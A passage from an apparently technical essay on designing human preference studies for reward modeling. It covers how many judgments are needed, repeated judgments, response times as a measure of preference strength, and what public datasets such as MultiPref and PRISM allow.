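To distinguish a choice rate p from 50% at the 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of success, a researcher needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

independent judgments. That is 20 judgments for a rate of 80%, 47 for 70%, 194 for 60% and 783 for 55%. Twenty annotators are therefore enough to find a strong majority on one pair but not a weak one. For a single annotator, 194 judgments of the same two essays would be pointless, since they would soon be answering from memory.

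Judgments are rarely independent in practice. In the older Arena log, results varied around the fitted scores 1.71 times as much as they would with independent votes. With that much variation, the number of judgments needed rises from 194 to about 330.

Pooling pairs makes the number of judgments needed manageable. A developer who wants to know whether annotators favour longer responses can combine all 300 pairs, because every pair has a longer response. The developer must define the attribute being tested before looking at the choices.

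Pooled judgments can be reliable even when individual ones aren't. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared chatbot responses containing advertisements. The researchers repeatedly split these judgments in half and estimated people's preferences from each half. The reliability of the estimates, where 1 is perfect, was 0.975 when the ads were labeled and 0.966 when they weren't. But averages of 350 judgments would have a reliability of 0.975 even if individual judgments had a correlation of only 0.1 with one another. The researchers therefore warn that their figures are not a ceiling on human performance.

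Searching for individual cycles has the opposite problem. If a researcher tests 100 triples at the 5% level, about five will look cyclic even if none are. The 53 language models in the newer Arena dataset form 23,426 triples, so about 1,170 could look cyclic by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 100 tests below 5%, the researcher would need about 460 judgments to tell 60% from 50%, instead of 194. Looking for cycles in the first session and testing only those in the second would take fewer judgments.

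### Cheaper additions

Most projects could not have everyone judge everything twice, but they could repeat a small random sample of judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this as a lightweight check. The 75 repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made up 7% of its judgments and gave a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points. A thousand repeats would reduce that to about ±3 points and add only 2.5% to a dataset of 40,000 comparisons. The sample should include near-ties, which the 75 repeats did not.

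In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were. The researchers repeated some pairs after a delay with the order reversed, and also included pairs of identical responses. Annotators gave identical pairs the top score in 31 of 32 cases. In a preference study, identical responses would measure position bias directly, because people who had to choose would have no other reason to favour one side. If a repeated pair is also swapped, a changed answer could come from either a slip or the new position, so some repeats should keep the original order.

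A "no preference" option helps to separate guesses from slips. In the memory study, people said "about the same" in 148 of the 821 judgments that the researchers kept (18%). But some annotators use the option to avoid hard comparisons, while others never use it. A form could instead require a choice and then ask whether it was close to a coin toss, so the developer could analyse the data with or without the uncertain answers. Annotators' ratings of how strongly they prefer a response are noisy too. In *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), using these ratings to train reward models on MultiPref improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

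Written reasons take more time. Wang and colleagues required annotators to justify each choice in HelpSteer3-Preference in one or two sentences. Reasons can reveal that an annotator read "helpful" as "complete", and annotators can review them later to find their own mistakes. However, they are poor evidence of what caused a choice, as Wu's choice-blindness experiment showed. Separate judgments of each quality are easier to analyse, and MultiPref already has them for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, alongside an overall preference.

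### Response times as a measure of difficulty

Response times take almost no effort to record. In the tilted-bar experiment that Xing reanalysed, with 25 people and 31,854 trials, the experimenters knew exactly how much closer one bar was to the target angle than the other. People took 2.2 seconds on average to respond when the bars were equally close, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while a single response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference.

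That is 350 times as much as the choice, but still very little. If all seven possible gaps (from −3 to 3) were equally common, identifying the size of the gap would take 1.95 bits, so one response time would supply less than 2% of that. The result also doesn't show that response times can distinguish a small gap from a large one that people barely notice. Both could slow people's choices, because both give them little evidence to go on. Xing cautions that the task was perceptual, whereas reward learning involves preferences.

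In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. They assume that evidence builds up faster when a preference is stronger, and that a person chooses once the evidence reaches a threshold. If every annotator has the same threshold, choices and response times together reveal the average strength of preference in the population, even with one judgment per anonymous person. This could help with the Pell Grant example, because the few students who need the information should choose it quickly. The method worked well on real choices between earlier and later payments. But a cautious annotator may have a higher threshold than a hasty one, and long responses take longer to read, so a slow choice may not mean a weak preference.

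Kaufmann and colleagues tested response times directly on language-model responses, using the times in MultiPref as a sign of how strong each preference was. The times were of no use, even when the researchers compared each annotator's times only with that annotator's other times on texts of similar length. Agreement between annotators, by contrast, improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points. The researchers suspect the times were uninformative because annotators also had to answer other questions and explain their choices. Recording the moment of choice separately would make the test fairer.

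### What existing datasets allow

Few public datasets have the structure these tests need. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms partly because the more widely used RLHF datasets rarely have anyone judge the same output twice.

| Dataset | People per item | Does anyone judge an item twice? | Complete triples of responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | Usually one | Not by design | No, only of language models |
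| MultiPref | Four | No | Few at most, with about two pairs per prompt |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three to five | No | No, with two responses per prompt |
| PRISM | One | In a few cases | No, people give scores |
| PluriHarms | 100 | No | No, people score prompts |

MultiPref is the most useful of these for studying differences between people, because it records who gave each label. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) identifies 80 annotators with enough labels to analyse individually. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset with 3,603 annotators from five countries, who could follow their own opinions instead of a rubric. This dataset is well suited to comparing groups, but the median annotator completed only 26 conversations. The dataset from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has 25 ratings for each of 750 responses, enough to show whether opinion is sharply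 divided but not whether each person would give the same rating again.

Three responses to a prompt are not enough to test transitivity, as *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) points out. If a judge prefers B to both A and C, the choice between A and C can't create a cycle. Researchers also need to say which triples they counted, because the same judge can seem twice as inconsistent in one study as in another. A judge who guesses produces cycles in a quarter of all complete triples, but in half of those where the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C.

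None of the five datasets in the table combines planned repeats, several annotators per pair and complete triples. Developers could fill part of this gap by extending an existing dataset. If the 80 frequent annotators in MultiPref each judged 60 of their old pairs again, the 4,800 new judgments would add about 11% to the dataset. They would show how often dissenters make the same choice again, though some people may have changed their minds in the long time since their first judgments.
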